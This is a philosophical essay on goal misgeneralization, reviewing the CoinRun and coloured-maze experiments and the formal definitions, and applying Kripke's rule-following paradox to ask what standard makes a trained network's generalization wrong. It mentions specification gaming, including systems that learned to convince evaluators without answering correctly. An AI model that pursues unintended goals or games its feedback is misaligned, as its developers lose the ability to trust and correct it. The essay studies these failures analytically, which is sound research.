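# What makes a generalization wrong: standards of correctness behind claims of goal misgeneralization

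## What a claim of goal misgeneralization says, and what it takes for granted

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in machine learning. A trained system remains competent in situations that differ from its training but behaves as if it were pursuing a goal other than the intended one, even though the training feedback was correct. The term dates from 2022, and AI safety researchers use it for one of the main ways a system could come to act against its developers' wishes. The definition contains the word "intended", and other versions contain "wrong", "undesired" or "incorrect". These words presuppose a standard of correctness that determines the right output for a given input, including inputs that training never covered.

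### Training, target functions and distribution shift

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A learning algorithm trains the network by running it on training cases, computing a score for its performance, and slightly changing the parameters to improve that score. The score is called a loss if the algorithm lowers it and a reward if the algorithm raises it. Rewards are used in reinforcement learning, where the network controls an agent that acts in an environment, such as a video game, and earns reward for some outcomes but not others. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation.

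People usually train a network to do well on new cases, which requires some idea of what doing well on them would be. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) represents this idea as a target function, f*, which maps every possible input to an output. In image classification, the inputs are pictures and the outputs are labels; in reinforcement learning, the inputs are states of the environment or histories of observations, and the outputs are actions. Training searches a family of functions, one for each setting of the parameters, for one that scores well on the training data. But two settings can score equally well on those data and still give different outputs elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases (its tendency to pick up some patterns more readily than others) and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values.

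The risk grows when a system is used in situations that differ from those it trained on, which is called distribution shift. Some shift is hard to avoid because developers often cannot collect training data that match the conditions of later use.

### A coin and a yellow line

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. A 2021 version of their paper spoke of "objective robustness failure"; they later adopted the present term from Shah and colleagues. Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Nothing else earns any reward. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The levels varied, so the agent could not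 get by on a memorized sequence of moves. For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random accessible spot. The agent still coped with the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. (Random coin positions in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the effect.)

Even the claim that the agent was heading for the right-hand end is a hypothesis. The coin had been beside a wall, so an agent that sought the wall would have behaved the same way. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going, which favours "move right" over "move to the wall". It is less clear whether the coin influenced the agent at all. In the original experiment, the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent blind to it would have. But Shah and colleagues,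 who repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, found nearly identical rewards with a visible and an invisible coin. The researchers could run all of these tests without any view about what the agent should do, because the tests concern its actual behaviour.

In CoinRun, hardly anyone would doubt that the agent went wrong, since the game still rewarded the agent for reaching the coin and the agent kept missing it. The verdict is less clear in a maze experiment from the same paper. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, which they placed at random so that location gave no clue. The test mazes contained no yellow line, only a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to go by colour or by shape. Excluding cases in which the route to the gem ran through the red line, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). The researchers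 call this goal misgeneralization "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". If they had wanted an agent that collects yellow things, the same runs would have counted as a success.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the maze with more than 1,000 agents, and they state their verdict under the same condition. They also found that the original set-up shrank the agent's image of the maze, which made line objects invisible about half of the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Part of the 89% may therefore reflect what the agent could see. In a simplified maze with redrawn objects, most of 100 agents that differed only in their random seed still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many went for the line when it was green instead of red. Their explanation is that yellow on a screen is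 a mixture of red and green, and that each agent had learned to detect its goal mainly through one of the colour channels. The evidence for this is good but incomplete, since an agent's preference between red and green lines accounts for a little over half of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56).

The maze is also useful because of how Ramanauskas and Şimşek score their agents. They measure preference as the share of test runs in which an agent picks up a given object first, and capability as the number of steps it needs to reach any object, which is about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moves at random. A reader can tell from these numbers that the agents are competent and have preferences without knowing which object was the right one.

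### Two definitions

Both of the 2022 papers define goal misgeneralization formally, and both definitions have a part that describes behaviour and a part that judges it.

Langosco and colleagues begin with an agent that an algorithm has trained to maximize a reward R, which they call the intended objective. They then compare two explanations of the agent's path through the test environment, its trajectory τ. On one explanation the system is an "agent" in a technical sense, and its moves serve some reward function. On the other it is a "device", which executes some policy that nothing has optimized. Since nobody knows in advance which reward function or which policy is at work, the definition averages over all of them, weighting each by its prior probability:

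P_agent(τ) = sum over reward functions R of P(τ given R) × prior(R)

P_device(τ) = sum over policies d of P(τ given d) × prior(d)

These averages are the agent mixture and the device mixture. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and the agent mixture, on average, assigns a higher probability to its trajectories in the test environment than the device mixture does.

The researchers checked the definition in a small gridworld in which any accessible square could be the goal. A policy that found the goal wherever it lay came out as an agent with probability 0.9999. So did a policy that walked competently to the place where the goal used to be. A policy that had memorized one route, and got stuck when its starting point moved, came out as an agent with probability 0.07. The mixtures thus tell competent behaviour from incompetent behaviour, which was their purpose,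 but they give the robust policy and the misgeneralizing one the same score. Only the clause about low reward separates those two. (The method is also hard to apply beyond toy cases, as Langosco and colleagues concede, because a useful prior over objectives is difficult to define and the sums quickly become intractable.)

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that applies to any learning system, not only those trained with reinforcement learning. They call a model capable of a task in a given setting if someone could tune it to do the task well there more quickly than they could teach it the task from scratch, though they stress that this definition is provisional. They call its behaviour consistent with a goal if the behaviour, without further tuning, can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well. The model need not represent the goal internally or have anything like a desire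 for it. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

The capability condition is an addition to the earlier definition by Langosco and colleagues. If the maze agent could not have learned to reach red lines without starting over, it might still satisfy that definition, but Shah and colleagues would classify it as a failure of capability. The condition plausibly holds, since an agent that finds its way to gems probably needs little tuning to find its way to lines. Its path to the gem is also consistent with the goal of reaching yellow things. The remaining claim is that reaching yellow things was not the intended goal, and no fact about the agent's skill or route bears on that.

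Both papers are ambiguous here. Shah and colleagues say that the scoring function gives the intended goal, and Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the "intended objective". Equating the goal with the reward causes no problem when the reward clearly covers the new case, as it does in CoinRun. But in the maze, training rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line, and it is not obvious what that reward implies for a maze without one.

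### Measuring goals without a standard

Later work has made the descriptive part more precise, and it confirms that researchers can carry out that part on its own. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. It measures how much better an observer predicts a system by assuming that the system optimizes this function, to some degree of competence, than by assuming that it acts at random. In the paper's example, a mouse finds cheese either to its left or to its right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction based on the cheese has an expected log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two directions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese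 gets the same score, because the cheese's location predicts its movements equally well. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* mentions that a minus sign could mark such avoidance, but even then the calculation would include nothing about where the mouse ought to go.

Capability can be treated similarly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a language model's actual performance on a task with how well it would have performed if it had fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means full goal-directedness, and 0 means random performance. An evaluator has to choose the task, but the method doesn't depend on whether anyone wants the task done.

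Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that any such measurement is objective. They argue, among other things, that the goal an observer attributes to an animal depends on how finely the observer specifies goals. A mouse could be described as seeking this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the formal measures depend on the same choice. The objection has some force against the view that a network has a single goal that can be read off its behaviour. It also applies to the maze, where "reach the yellow object" and "reach whatever is bright in the red channel" fit many of the same runs. But agreeing on how finely to specify goals would only improve the description of what the agent pursues, without establishing what it was supposed to pursue.

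### Two neighbouring failures

A system can misbehave in a new situation without misgeneralizing a goal. In a capability failure, the system stops doing anything sensible. A CoinRun agent that fails this way dies or gets stuck, and its behaviour serves no other goal. Both 2022 papers treat goal misgeneralization as more dangerous than capability failure, because a system that keeps its skills can use them to bring about very bad outcomes, while an incompetent system mostly causes accidents.

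Specification gaming is a different fault, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in the loss or reward that its designers wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two faults by the system's score on the reward function, which is high in specification gaming and low in goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues distinguish them by the feedback, which is incorrect in specification gaming but only underspecified in goal misgeneralization, where several goals fit it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can exhibit both faults if its designers specify the goal imperfectly and it then generalizes badly.

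This boundary also depends on a standard, because calling the feedback correct means comparing it with something other than the feedback. Shah and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective that the designers have in mind, the design objective that they actually build into the training score, and the revealed objective that best describes the system's behaviour. Specification gaming is a discrepancy between the ideal and design objectives, and goal misgeneralization is a discrepancy between the design and revealed objectives. Applying this scheme requires knowledge of the feedback that is sometimes missing. Shah and colleagues leave one of their language-model cases open because they do not know which answers the human raters preferred. The scheme also makes the training score the standard for goal misgeneralization, although "intended goal" would more naturally refer to what the designers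 had in mind.

### Definitions since 2022

The definition has changed little in the several years since the two papers appeared, though AI systems have changed a great deal. Recent versions appear in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind strategy paper; *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues; and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of failures in autonomous systems built on language models. The table separates what each definition describes from the words that bring in a standard.

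| Work | What the system does | Words that bring in a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Acts in a goal-directed way in a new environment | "low" test reward; "intended objective" |
| Shah and colleagues | Has the relevant capabilities; its behaviour fits another goal | "intended goal" |
| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | Learns a goal that fits its training | the goal turns out to be "wrong" |
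| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Learns a goal consistent with the training data | "unintended goal"; "undesired outputs" |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Keeps its capabilities and behaves as if pursuing a proxy goal | "true goal"; "intended goal" |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Draws general lessons from its training data | "incorrect" lessons |
| *Trustworthy Agentic AI* | Pursues a different objective at deployment | "intended objectives" |

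Several of the newer versions omit an explicit condition about capability, but all of them keep an evaluative term. When these works indicate what standard that term relies on, they usually refer to what designers and developers intend or want, and they do not argue for that choice.

The most formal treatment, by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, assumes the standard of correctness by taking as given a true goal and a proxy goal, both reward functions. A training situation, or level, is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a fixed amount C. Goal misgeneralization is a risk when distinguishing levels make up a small share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. They prove that if α is no greater than the margin by which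 training may miss the optimum, then standard training can produce a policy that is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls short on the true goal by more than βC.

The theorem holds for any pair of goals whose returns share a common scale. In the maze, either "reach the line" or "reach the yellow object" could be called the true goal and the other the proxy, and the proof would still hold. The analysis also assumes that a reliable reward signal favours the true goal in the distinguishing levels, which means that someone has already decided what is right there. This assumption is reasonable for finding training methods that resist goal misgeneralization, but it means that the mathematics depends on a standard of correctness it cannot supply.

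### A relation between a network, a function and a set of inputs

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes both goal misgeneralization and specification gaming as properties of the AI system itself, so that "examining the model is sufficient to assess misalignment (for specific inputs)". It reaches this conclusion by counting the specification as a property of the model. If "the model" means the trained network, the conclusion does not follow. The gem-seeking network has the same parameters whether its designers wanted lines or yellow objects, so even a thorough examination of those parameters would reveal the same facts in both cases.

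A claim of goal misgeneralization is about a network, a target function f* and a set of inputs outside training. It is true when the network agrees with f* closely enough in training but, on the new inputs, remains competent, departs from f* and behaves in a way that fits some other goal. Changing the network, the target function or the inputs can change whether the claim is true.

Three functions agree on every training maze. One directs the agent to the object with the trained shape, another to the object with the trained colour, and a third only to yellow lines, giving no direction where there are none. In 89% of the runs that the researchers counted, the agent misgeneralized relative to the shape function but generalized correctly relative to the colour function. Relative to the third function, its behaviour in those runs was neither right nor wrong, because the mazes contained no yellow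 lines.

Anyone who says without qualification that the agent misgeneralized is therefore claiming that one of these functions is f*, and something has to make that claim true. There are four main candidates: the designers' intention, which most of the definitions use; the training loss or reward, which Shah and colleagues use in theirs; the data distribution, meaning the wider population of cases from which the training examples came; and downstream use, meaning the purposes the system serves once people rely on it. One can also hold that "mis" records only a mismatch with some chosen f* and implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. Anyone who wants a candidate to support more than this has to answer the philosopher Saul Kripke's objection about rules in general, that facts about what someone does, or is disposed to do, leave open what they ought to do.

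## Kripke's objection and what it demands of a standard

Kripke set out his objection in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. He gives the argument to an imaginary sceptic and presents it as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him. The sceptic concludes that nobody ever means anything by a word. Kripke finds this conclusion intolerable and proposes a response that relies on agreement within a community of speakers. But he accepts the sceptic's claim that no fact about an individual speaker determines what that speaker means by a word.

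### Plus and quus

Suppose that a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. (The exact figure doesn't matter, since everyone has some such limit.) A friend now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. The sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5. In the past, he suggests, she used the plus sign for a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

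All of her earlier answers fit quus as well as plus. If she has always used the sign for quus and wants to keep using it that way, then 5 is the right answer.

Kripke calls this suggestion wild and has no doubt that it is false. But if it is false, some fact must make it false, and her past answers do not. The fact that she used to say "plus" to herself does not make it false either, because the sceptic is asking what she meant by the word.

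The shape and colour functions in the maze experiment differ only in the test mazes, just as plus and quus differ only when at least one of the numbers is 57 or more. If anything, the maze is the harder case, because somebody might well want an agent that collects yellow things, while nobody wants a machine that computes quus.

### What makes an answer right

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways in which 125 can be correct. It is arithmetically correct because it is the sum of 68 and 57, which the sceptic accepts. It is also the correct answer to "68 + 57" as the woman uses those signs, but only if she uses "+" for addition. The sceptic disputes that she does, but does not doubt anyone's memory or arithmetic.

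He even grants her perfect recall and access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour. If she still cannot point to anything that makes plus the function she meant, then there is no such fact, since it could not have been hidden from her. Most commentators therefore read the challenge as one about what meaning consists in, not how anyone knows it, although the philosopher Hannah Ginsborg has argued that questions about knowledge matter more to it than this reading allows. The challenge also applies to what she means now, since if no fact settled what she meant in the past, presumably none settles what she means today.

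The sceptic's generous assumptions are nearly realistic for a trained network, since engineers can store every training case, score and parameter. As in the maze, though, they would still need a reason to treat one function rather than another as f*.

### The regress of interpretations

The woman might reply that she learned a procedure as well as a set of examples. To add x and y, she counts out x marbles in one heap and y in another, pushes the heaps together and counts the result. The sceptic answers that by "count" she may always have meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless someone formed it by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more items, in which case the answer is 5. If she explains "count" by a further rule, he can reinterpret that rule too.

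This is the regress of interpretations. She can continue it forever, or she can stop at a rule that supposedly has only one reading. If she stops, she has to explain why that rule can't be reinterpreted in the same way as the others.

Making the rules more precise does not solve the problem. *Kripke's paradox and the Church–Turing thesis* (Sprevak, 2008) extends it to the basic operations of a computer. An instruction to scan a symbol could be an instruction to "squan" it, which is the same as scanning except that squanning the symbol "57" gives "5". So although a specification of f* in program code is much less ambiguous in practice than one in English, the text of the code does not determine how it should be interpreted.

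But the regress has a limit, as Sprevak also points out. If certain basic terms already have settled meanings, then an algorithm that uses only those terms is settled too, and the sceptic cannot raise the same doubt about the algorithm. One rule can be explained by another, provided that the chain ends in something whose content does not depend on a further rule.

Simplicity is one candidate for ending it, since plus is surely simpler than quus. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reports two of Kripke's answers: nobody has worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and any human measure would itself need interpreting. Followers of the philosopher David Lewis have a bolder version, on which some distinctions are natural whatever anyone thinks of them, and people's words refer to the natural distinction closest to their use. Burgess finds this incredible, though he admits that his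 disbelief is not an argument and wonders whether Kripke could give one. Even if Lewis's followers are right about plus, their idea helps little in the maze, where shape and colour are both natural ways to sort objects.

### Two conditions

Kripke sets two conditions on any fact offered in reply to the sceptic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls them the extensionality and normativity conditions.

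The extensionality condition requires the fact to single out one function over all its cases. The fact must make 110 the correct answer to 55 + 55 and 125 the correct answer to 68 + 57, and must also settle the correct answer for pairs of numbers that nobody will ever add. Likewise, whatever gives an ordinary word like "green" its meaning must pick out the green things and not the "grue" things, which are green before some date and blue afterwards. Most philosophers accept this condition, including those who don't expect anyone to explain meaning in non-semantic terms.

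To meet the normativity condition, the fact must show why the woman is justified in answering 125, or why she ought to. A record of all the answers she will give might single out one function, but it would not show that she should give any of them.

### The case against dispositions

The most discussed reply appeals to dispositions. On a simple version, to mean plus is to be disposed to give the sum when asked. Kripke makes three objections.

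One objection is that dispositions are finite, because people die and some numbers are too long for anyone to take in. The sceptic can therefore redefine quus to agree with plus for every pair of numbers small enough for the woman to have any disposition to add them, and to give 5 for all other pairs. Her dispositions fit both functions. A defender might appeal to what she would say if she had a larger brain and a longer life. Kripke answers that nobody has any idea what she would say, and that the extra brain matter might drive her insane. If the defender adds that she would carry out her intentions, he assumes that she intended plus, which is the point at issue.

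The philosopher Simon Blackburn defended this kind of idealization with the example of a glass. An ordinary glass is disposed to break if someone strikes it near Alpha Centauri, even though it will never get there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would have the same physical make-up there as here, whereas a person who could handle the enormous numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody concludes that she has the potential to become world champion. Boghossian's reply seems right, because a disposition she would have only if she were a different kind of creature is not one of her dispositions.

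Another objection is that dispositions include mistakes. Suppose a man regularly forgets to carry, and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If his dispositions fix what he means by "+", then he means a function for which 28 is correct, and he has made no mistake. His teacher would say he means addition and gets it wrong, but to say this she needs a standard that doesn't come from his dispositions.

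Finally, dispositions concern what a person will or would say. According to Kripke, if the woman means plus, it follows that she should answer 125, but not that she will, since she may be tired or distracted. He thinks almost all the objections to the dispositional account come down to this one.

Unlike a person, a trained network with fixed parameters assigns an output, or a set of probabilities over outputs, to every input it can accept, including inputs that nobody will ever show it. Its dispositions therefore determine one function, and the finitude objection loses most of its force. But that function is the network's own. If it were f*, the CoinRun agent would have been right to run past the coin, and no network could ever misgeneralize. Someone could try to avoid this by counting only some of the network's dispositions, such as those it shows in training levels, but these fit several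 target functions. Adding selected dispositions from outside training would narrow the choice, but the selection would need a justification, which would then be the real standard.

### Obligation, justification and guidance

Philosophers disagree about what the normativity condition requires. On the most debated reading, it concerns obligation, so if "+" means addition, speakers ought to use it in certain ways simply because of what it means. Daniel Whiting defends a milder version, on which speakers may apply a word correctly and ought not to apply it incorrectly, though other considerations can override both the permission and the obligation. Critics accept that words have conditions of correct use but deny that any "ought" follows from them. This dispute also bears on the "mis" in "misgeneralization".

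Other readers take the condition to be about justification. Kripke says that a speaker's answer is not a leap in the dark, and these readers think that the fact about meaning must supply her reason for it. Martin Kusch, for instance, requires a mental state that instructs the speaker and that she can cite to justify both her answer and how she reached it. José Zalabardo takes the condition to concern knowledge. On his reading, a speaker is justified only if, in deciding whether a word applies, she consciously engages with the facts that determine whether it does. Dispositions are poor candidates for the fact about meaning on all of these readings, because a person's tendency to say 125 does not give her a reason to say it, and people do not usually consult their tendencies before they answer.

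Lawson (2025), in *Kripkenstein's Monster*, divides Kripke's demands differently, into four constraints on a successful reply. The fact that gives a word its meaning must determine correct use in every possible case (Infinity), speakers must have cognitive access to it (Access), it must direct them in using the word (Guidance), and it must leave room for them to be wrong (Error). Kripke traces the paradox to a clash between Infinity and Access, because a finite mind would have to contain an infinity of answers. Lawson denies that they clash, arguing that the mind needs only a process it can carry on indefinitely, not a completed list. This removes the strict contradiction, but the sceptic can still ask which process the mind is carrying on.

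In Lawson's view, the paradox arises from Guidance and Error, two claims that are plausible from different points of view. When Kripke argues for Guidance, he usually writes in the first person singular, about how he instructs himself to answer. When he argues for Error, he switches to "we" or the third person and describes people who forget to carry. It seems obvious from the inside that meaning guides use, and from the outside that people can use words wrongly. Lawson thinks the difficulty is that the two claims depend on different ways of doing philosophy, not that they contradict each other. Guidance depends on starting from the contents of one's own mind, and Error on starting from the world as science and common sense describe it. Kripke's shifts of pronoun are only suggestive evidence for such a broad diagnosis, but the distinction is useful whether or not she has found the source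 of the paradox.

The distinction between the error constraint and guidance is especially useful for networks. Researchers who say that an agent misgeneralized are judging it from outside. Their judgment clearly needs the error constraint, but it is much less clear that the agent needs guidance from the standard. Nobody has to suppose that the maze agent grasped a rule about lines and consulted it at each junction. Guidance matters more for the people who decide which outputs to reward, correct or report as failures. A standard they could never consult might still make an output wrong, but it could not give them a reason to treat that output as wrong.

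### Adding machines

A defender of plus might argue that an adding machine embodies the function, and that perhaps a person who means plus contains something like one. Kripke discusses this proposal briefly in his book (pp. 32–35), and he developed his answer in lectures in 1984. There he argued against functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of a computer program, which different kinds of hardware can run. Burgess's account is based on a transcript of one of these lectures, in which Kripke stressed that he was speaking for himself and not for Wittgenstein.

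Burgess describes the argument using multiplication. A real machine has limited memory, so it cannot multiply numbers of every size. The functionalist can answer that the abstract program is what matters, and that it has no such limit. But every physical machine realizes its program imperfectly, because it has limited storage, sometimes malfunctions and eventually breaks down. Its outputs therefore also fit "nultiplication", which gives the product for inputs below some enormous number N and zero otherwise. If N is larger than any number anyone will ever ask a machine to multiply, nobody will ever see the difference.

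The obvious response is that the machine would give the product if it did not malfunction. Burgess calls Kripke's answer the most crucial point in the discussion. A machine malfunctions when it does not do what it is supposed to do, and what it is supposed to do depends on the program that someone takes it to implement. The claim that a machine is malfunctioning is therefore incomplete until it specifies a program. It may well be a physical fact that the machine is malfunctioning as an implementation of one program, but the same machine, in the same state, may be working perfectly as an implementation of another. Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes the result as a circle, because we have to set aside a machine's breakdowns to find out which function it computes, but we have to know which function it computes to recognize its breakdowns. Feser (2012),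 in *Kripke contra computationalism*, gives the example of a machine with a stuck gear, which could be doing exactly what some eccentric program requires.

An engineer can learn a great deal by opening a machine and looking, but its wiring doesn't by itself show whether its output is correct. Take a circuit that adds whole numbers stored in eight binary digits, the largest of which is 255. Asked for 255 + 1, it outputs 0, and anyone who can read the circuit diagram can predict this. That output is an error if the circuit is supposed to do ordinary addition, but correct if it is supposed to do arithmetic that wraps round to 0 after 255, as a clock wraps round after 12. The same circuit could be meant for either, since programmers have uses for both.

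In practice these doubts rarely arise, because people design adding machines to carry out particular programs, and the designers' intentions settle what counts as a breakdown. Kripke can accept this, since he denies only that the physical machine settles it alone. Brains have no human designer, and according to Feser, Buechner argues that natural selection cannot take the designer's place. *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (Buechner 2018) applies Kripke's argument to computers in general and considers letting users stipulate the function, but leaves open which users would be entitled to do so.

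Trained networks have designers too, but they specify less of the mechanism than the designer of an adding machine does. The adding machine's designer makes drawings that show what each gear is for, so a stuck gear is a departure from the drawings. The designers of the maze agent chose a network architecture, a training algorithm and a reward. The algorithm then set the parameters, and nobody specified what each one was for. When the agent went to the gem, no part of it had broken, and the computer ran the network exactly as its parameters specified. The complaint is that the resulting function was the wrong one.

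### Stabler's reply

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the charge of circularity fails. On the standard account, roughly, a physical system computes a function if its states correspond to inputs and outputs so that the laws of nature take it from each input to the output the function assigns. Stabler thinks a very minor and natural elaboration of this account answers Kripke. The elaborated account applies to a machine operating normally, so if the machine eventually jams or runs out of storage, that does not show it was computing something else.

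This works up to a point. An engineer can describe suitable conditions without mentioning addition. She can require that the voltage stays within a certain range, that every gear turns freely and that someone adds storage whenever the machine needs it. Physics then determines what the machine would do under those conditions, and that behavior may well fit plus and no other function. The idealization is also more modest than the one Boghossian rejected, since the machine can keep the same working parts when storage is added. So there is a non-circular sense in which a machine computes one function and not another.

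But the engineer could also write down conditions that include a stuck gear, and under those the machine computes a different function. Since both descriptions are true, Stabler needs a reason to call only the conditions without a stuck gear normal. If "normal" means "usual", a machine that usually jams is computing the function that it computes when jammed, and the problem of systematic error returns. If "normal" means "as the designers planned", the designers supply the standard. Stabler's account may satisfy a functionalist who wants only to describe what a system computes under stated conditions, but it doesn't justify saying that the system should have computed something else. It helps even less with the maze, because the agent was operating normally when it went to the gem.

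### Four questions for any standard

Kripke's argument does not show that networks have no standard of correctness. It shows that their behaviour, dispositions and physical workings do not supply one on their own, and it yields four questions to ask about the designers' intention, the training loss or reward, the data distribution and downstream use:

1. Does the candidate fix an answer outside the training cases? This is the extensionality condition. A candidate may fix some answers and not others, so it could settle CoinRun and leave the maze open.
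2. Does it allow error? If whatever the network does counts as right, the candidate is not a standard.
3. Does it explain why the answer ought to be given, and not only that it will be? This is the normativity condition, and a candidate that fails it may still support the weaker claim that the network's output does not match f*.
4. Does it avoid borrowing its content from something equally open to the sceptic? A candidate that fixes f* only through a sentence, a program or a thought has to say what fixes the interpretation of that sentence, program or thought.

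## The designers' intention as the standard

Most definitions of goal misgeneralization refer to an intended goal. The simplest view takes this phrase literally and holds that the designers' intentions determine f*. People build a network for some purpose, and the network goes wrong when it does something else. On this view, the maze agent that went to the gem misgeneralized only if its designers wanted it to collect lines.

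People judge other artefacts in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of a phone app that is meant to block calls from call centres and starts blocking the owner's friends. On a causal theory of function, an artefact's function depends on its physical capacities, so blocking friends would simply be a new function of the app. On an intentional theory, the function is the one that the designer or user had in mind, so the app is malfunctioning. The intentional theory also separates functions from side effects, such as the heat a phone gives off during a long call. (What users want can differ from what designers want, and is a separate candidate for the standard.)

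### Specifications and theories

Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, explains how an intention can turn a piece of mathematics into a standard for a program. His example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both:

Gcd(x, y, z) if and only if z divides x, z divides y, and no larger number divides both

A short program based on Euclid's algorithm finds this number. It divides x by y and keeps the remainder. While the remainder is not 0, it replaces x with y and y with the remainder, and divides again. When the remainder is 0, it outputs the current y. Given 48 and 18, it gets remainders of 12, 6 and 0, and outputs 6.

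In Turner's view, the definition of Gcd, which doesn't mention any program, becomes a specification only when somebody takes it to govern this one. The program is then correct if Gcd(x, y, z) is true whenever the program outputs z for x and y. Suppose a programmer mistypes the last line, so that the program outputs x instead of y. Given 48 and 18, it now outputs 12, which does not divide 18. To fix this, the programmer corrects the program and leaves the definition as it is.

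Turner contrasts this with someone who finds the program on a scrap of paper, in a language she doesn't know. She runs it on some numbers and guesses that it computes the greatest common divisor. For her, the definition is a theory of what the program does. If the program outputs 12 for 48 and 18, she gives up the theory, whereas the programmer, comparing the same definition with the same output, would change the program.

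In the maze, "the agent goes to lines" is false as a theory, and researchers replaced it with better theories about colour. If the sentence is a specification instead, the agent violates it each time it goes to the gem. Measurements of goals and capabilities produce theories, and a theory becomes a specification only when somebody adopts it as one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Turner regards his account as an idealization, because developers sometimes revise specifications that would be physically impossible or too expensive to meet, or that misstate what the client wanted. The last reason makes the client's intention the standard for the specification itself. Turner describes how developers interview clients, form a theory of what they want and revise it until it is stable. When developers adopt that theory as the specification, it is "hardened into a rule", a phrase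 Turner takes from Wittgenstein.

### Rapaport's objection

Turner also thinks that purposes belong to the nature of programs and other artefacts. *Programming Languages as Technical Artifacts* (Turner, 2013) argues that doing arithmetic by accident does not make an object a calculator. Rapaport disagrees in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs* (2019). He takes the basic form of a program to be just "Do A" rather than "In order to accomplish goal G, do A". He argues that a program written to compute one function may compute another and still express a good algorithm, and that a program that performs arbitrary arithmetic for no reason is still a program. Citing Buechner's work on Kripke's argument, he adds that it may be logically impossible to determine which function a program is supposed to compute.

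Rapaport seems right about what a program is, but the intention view doesn't require purposes to be part of programs. It requires a purpose only when someone calls an output wrong, so a program that nobody wants anything from has no bugs.

One of Rapaport's own stories supports the view. His wife opened a restaurant and wrote him detailed instructions for the morning's paperwork and banking. The instructions had gaps, and to fill them he needed to know why he was doing each task. He concludes that she had given him only the sketch of an algorithm, and that with a complete one he wouldn't have needed to ask why. Training cases are also a sketch, since they don't specify what the agent should do in the test mazes. Anyone who has to specify it will naturally ask what the agent is for.

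### When nobody has written the function down

The definition of the greatest common divisor determines the correct answer for every pair of positive whole numbers before anyone runs the program. People who train networks rarely have such a definition, and they often choose training because they can't write one. Nobody knows how to define "picture of a cat" in terms of pixels, for instance. The designers have examples, a score and some idea of what they want. On the intention view, that idea has to serve as the standard of correctness, as the definition did for Turner.

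The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alan Turing's 1950 distinction between errors of functioning, in which a machine fails to carry out its program, and errors of conclusion, in which it carries out the program but fails at its task. The maze agent's computer carried out its program, so if the agent made an error, it was an error of conclusion. To identify such an error, we have to know the task, which we can't learn from the computer's workings.

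An intention clearly allows for error, because whether a team wants its agent to collect lines doesn't depend on where the agent goes. This stops being true if the team revises its account of what it wanted to match what it got. An intention also partly explains why an output ought to be given. A team that means to build a line collector has a reason to change an agent that collects gems. But this is a reason for the team, and it is only as good as the team's aim. Primiero, in *Design, Malfunction, Validity*, points out that when an attacker alters a system's design, the system complies with the altered design and so, strictly speaking, does not malfunction. To say that it has gone wrong, we have to put the owner's intention ahead of the attacker's, and that needs a further justification, such as ownership.

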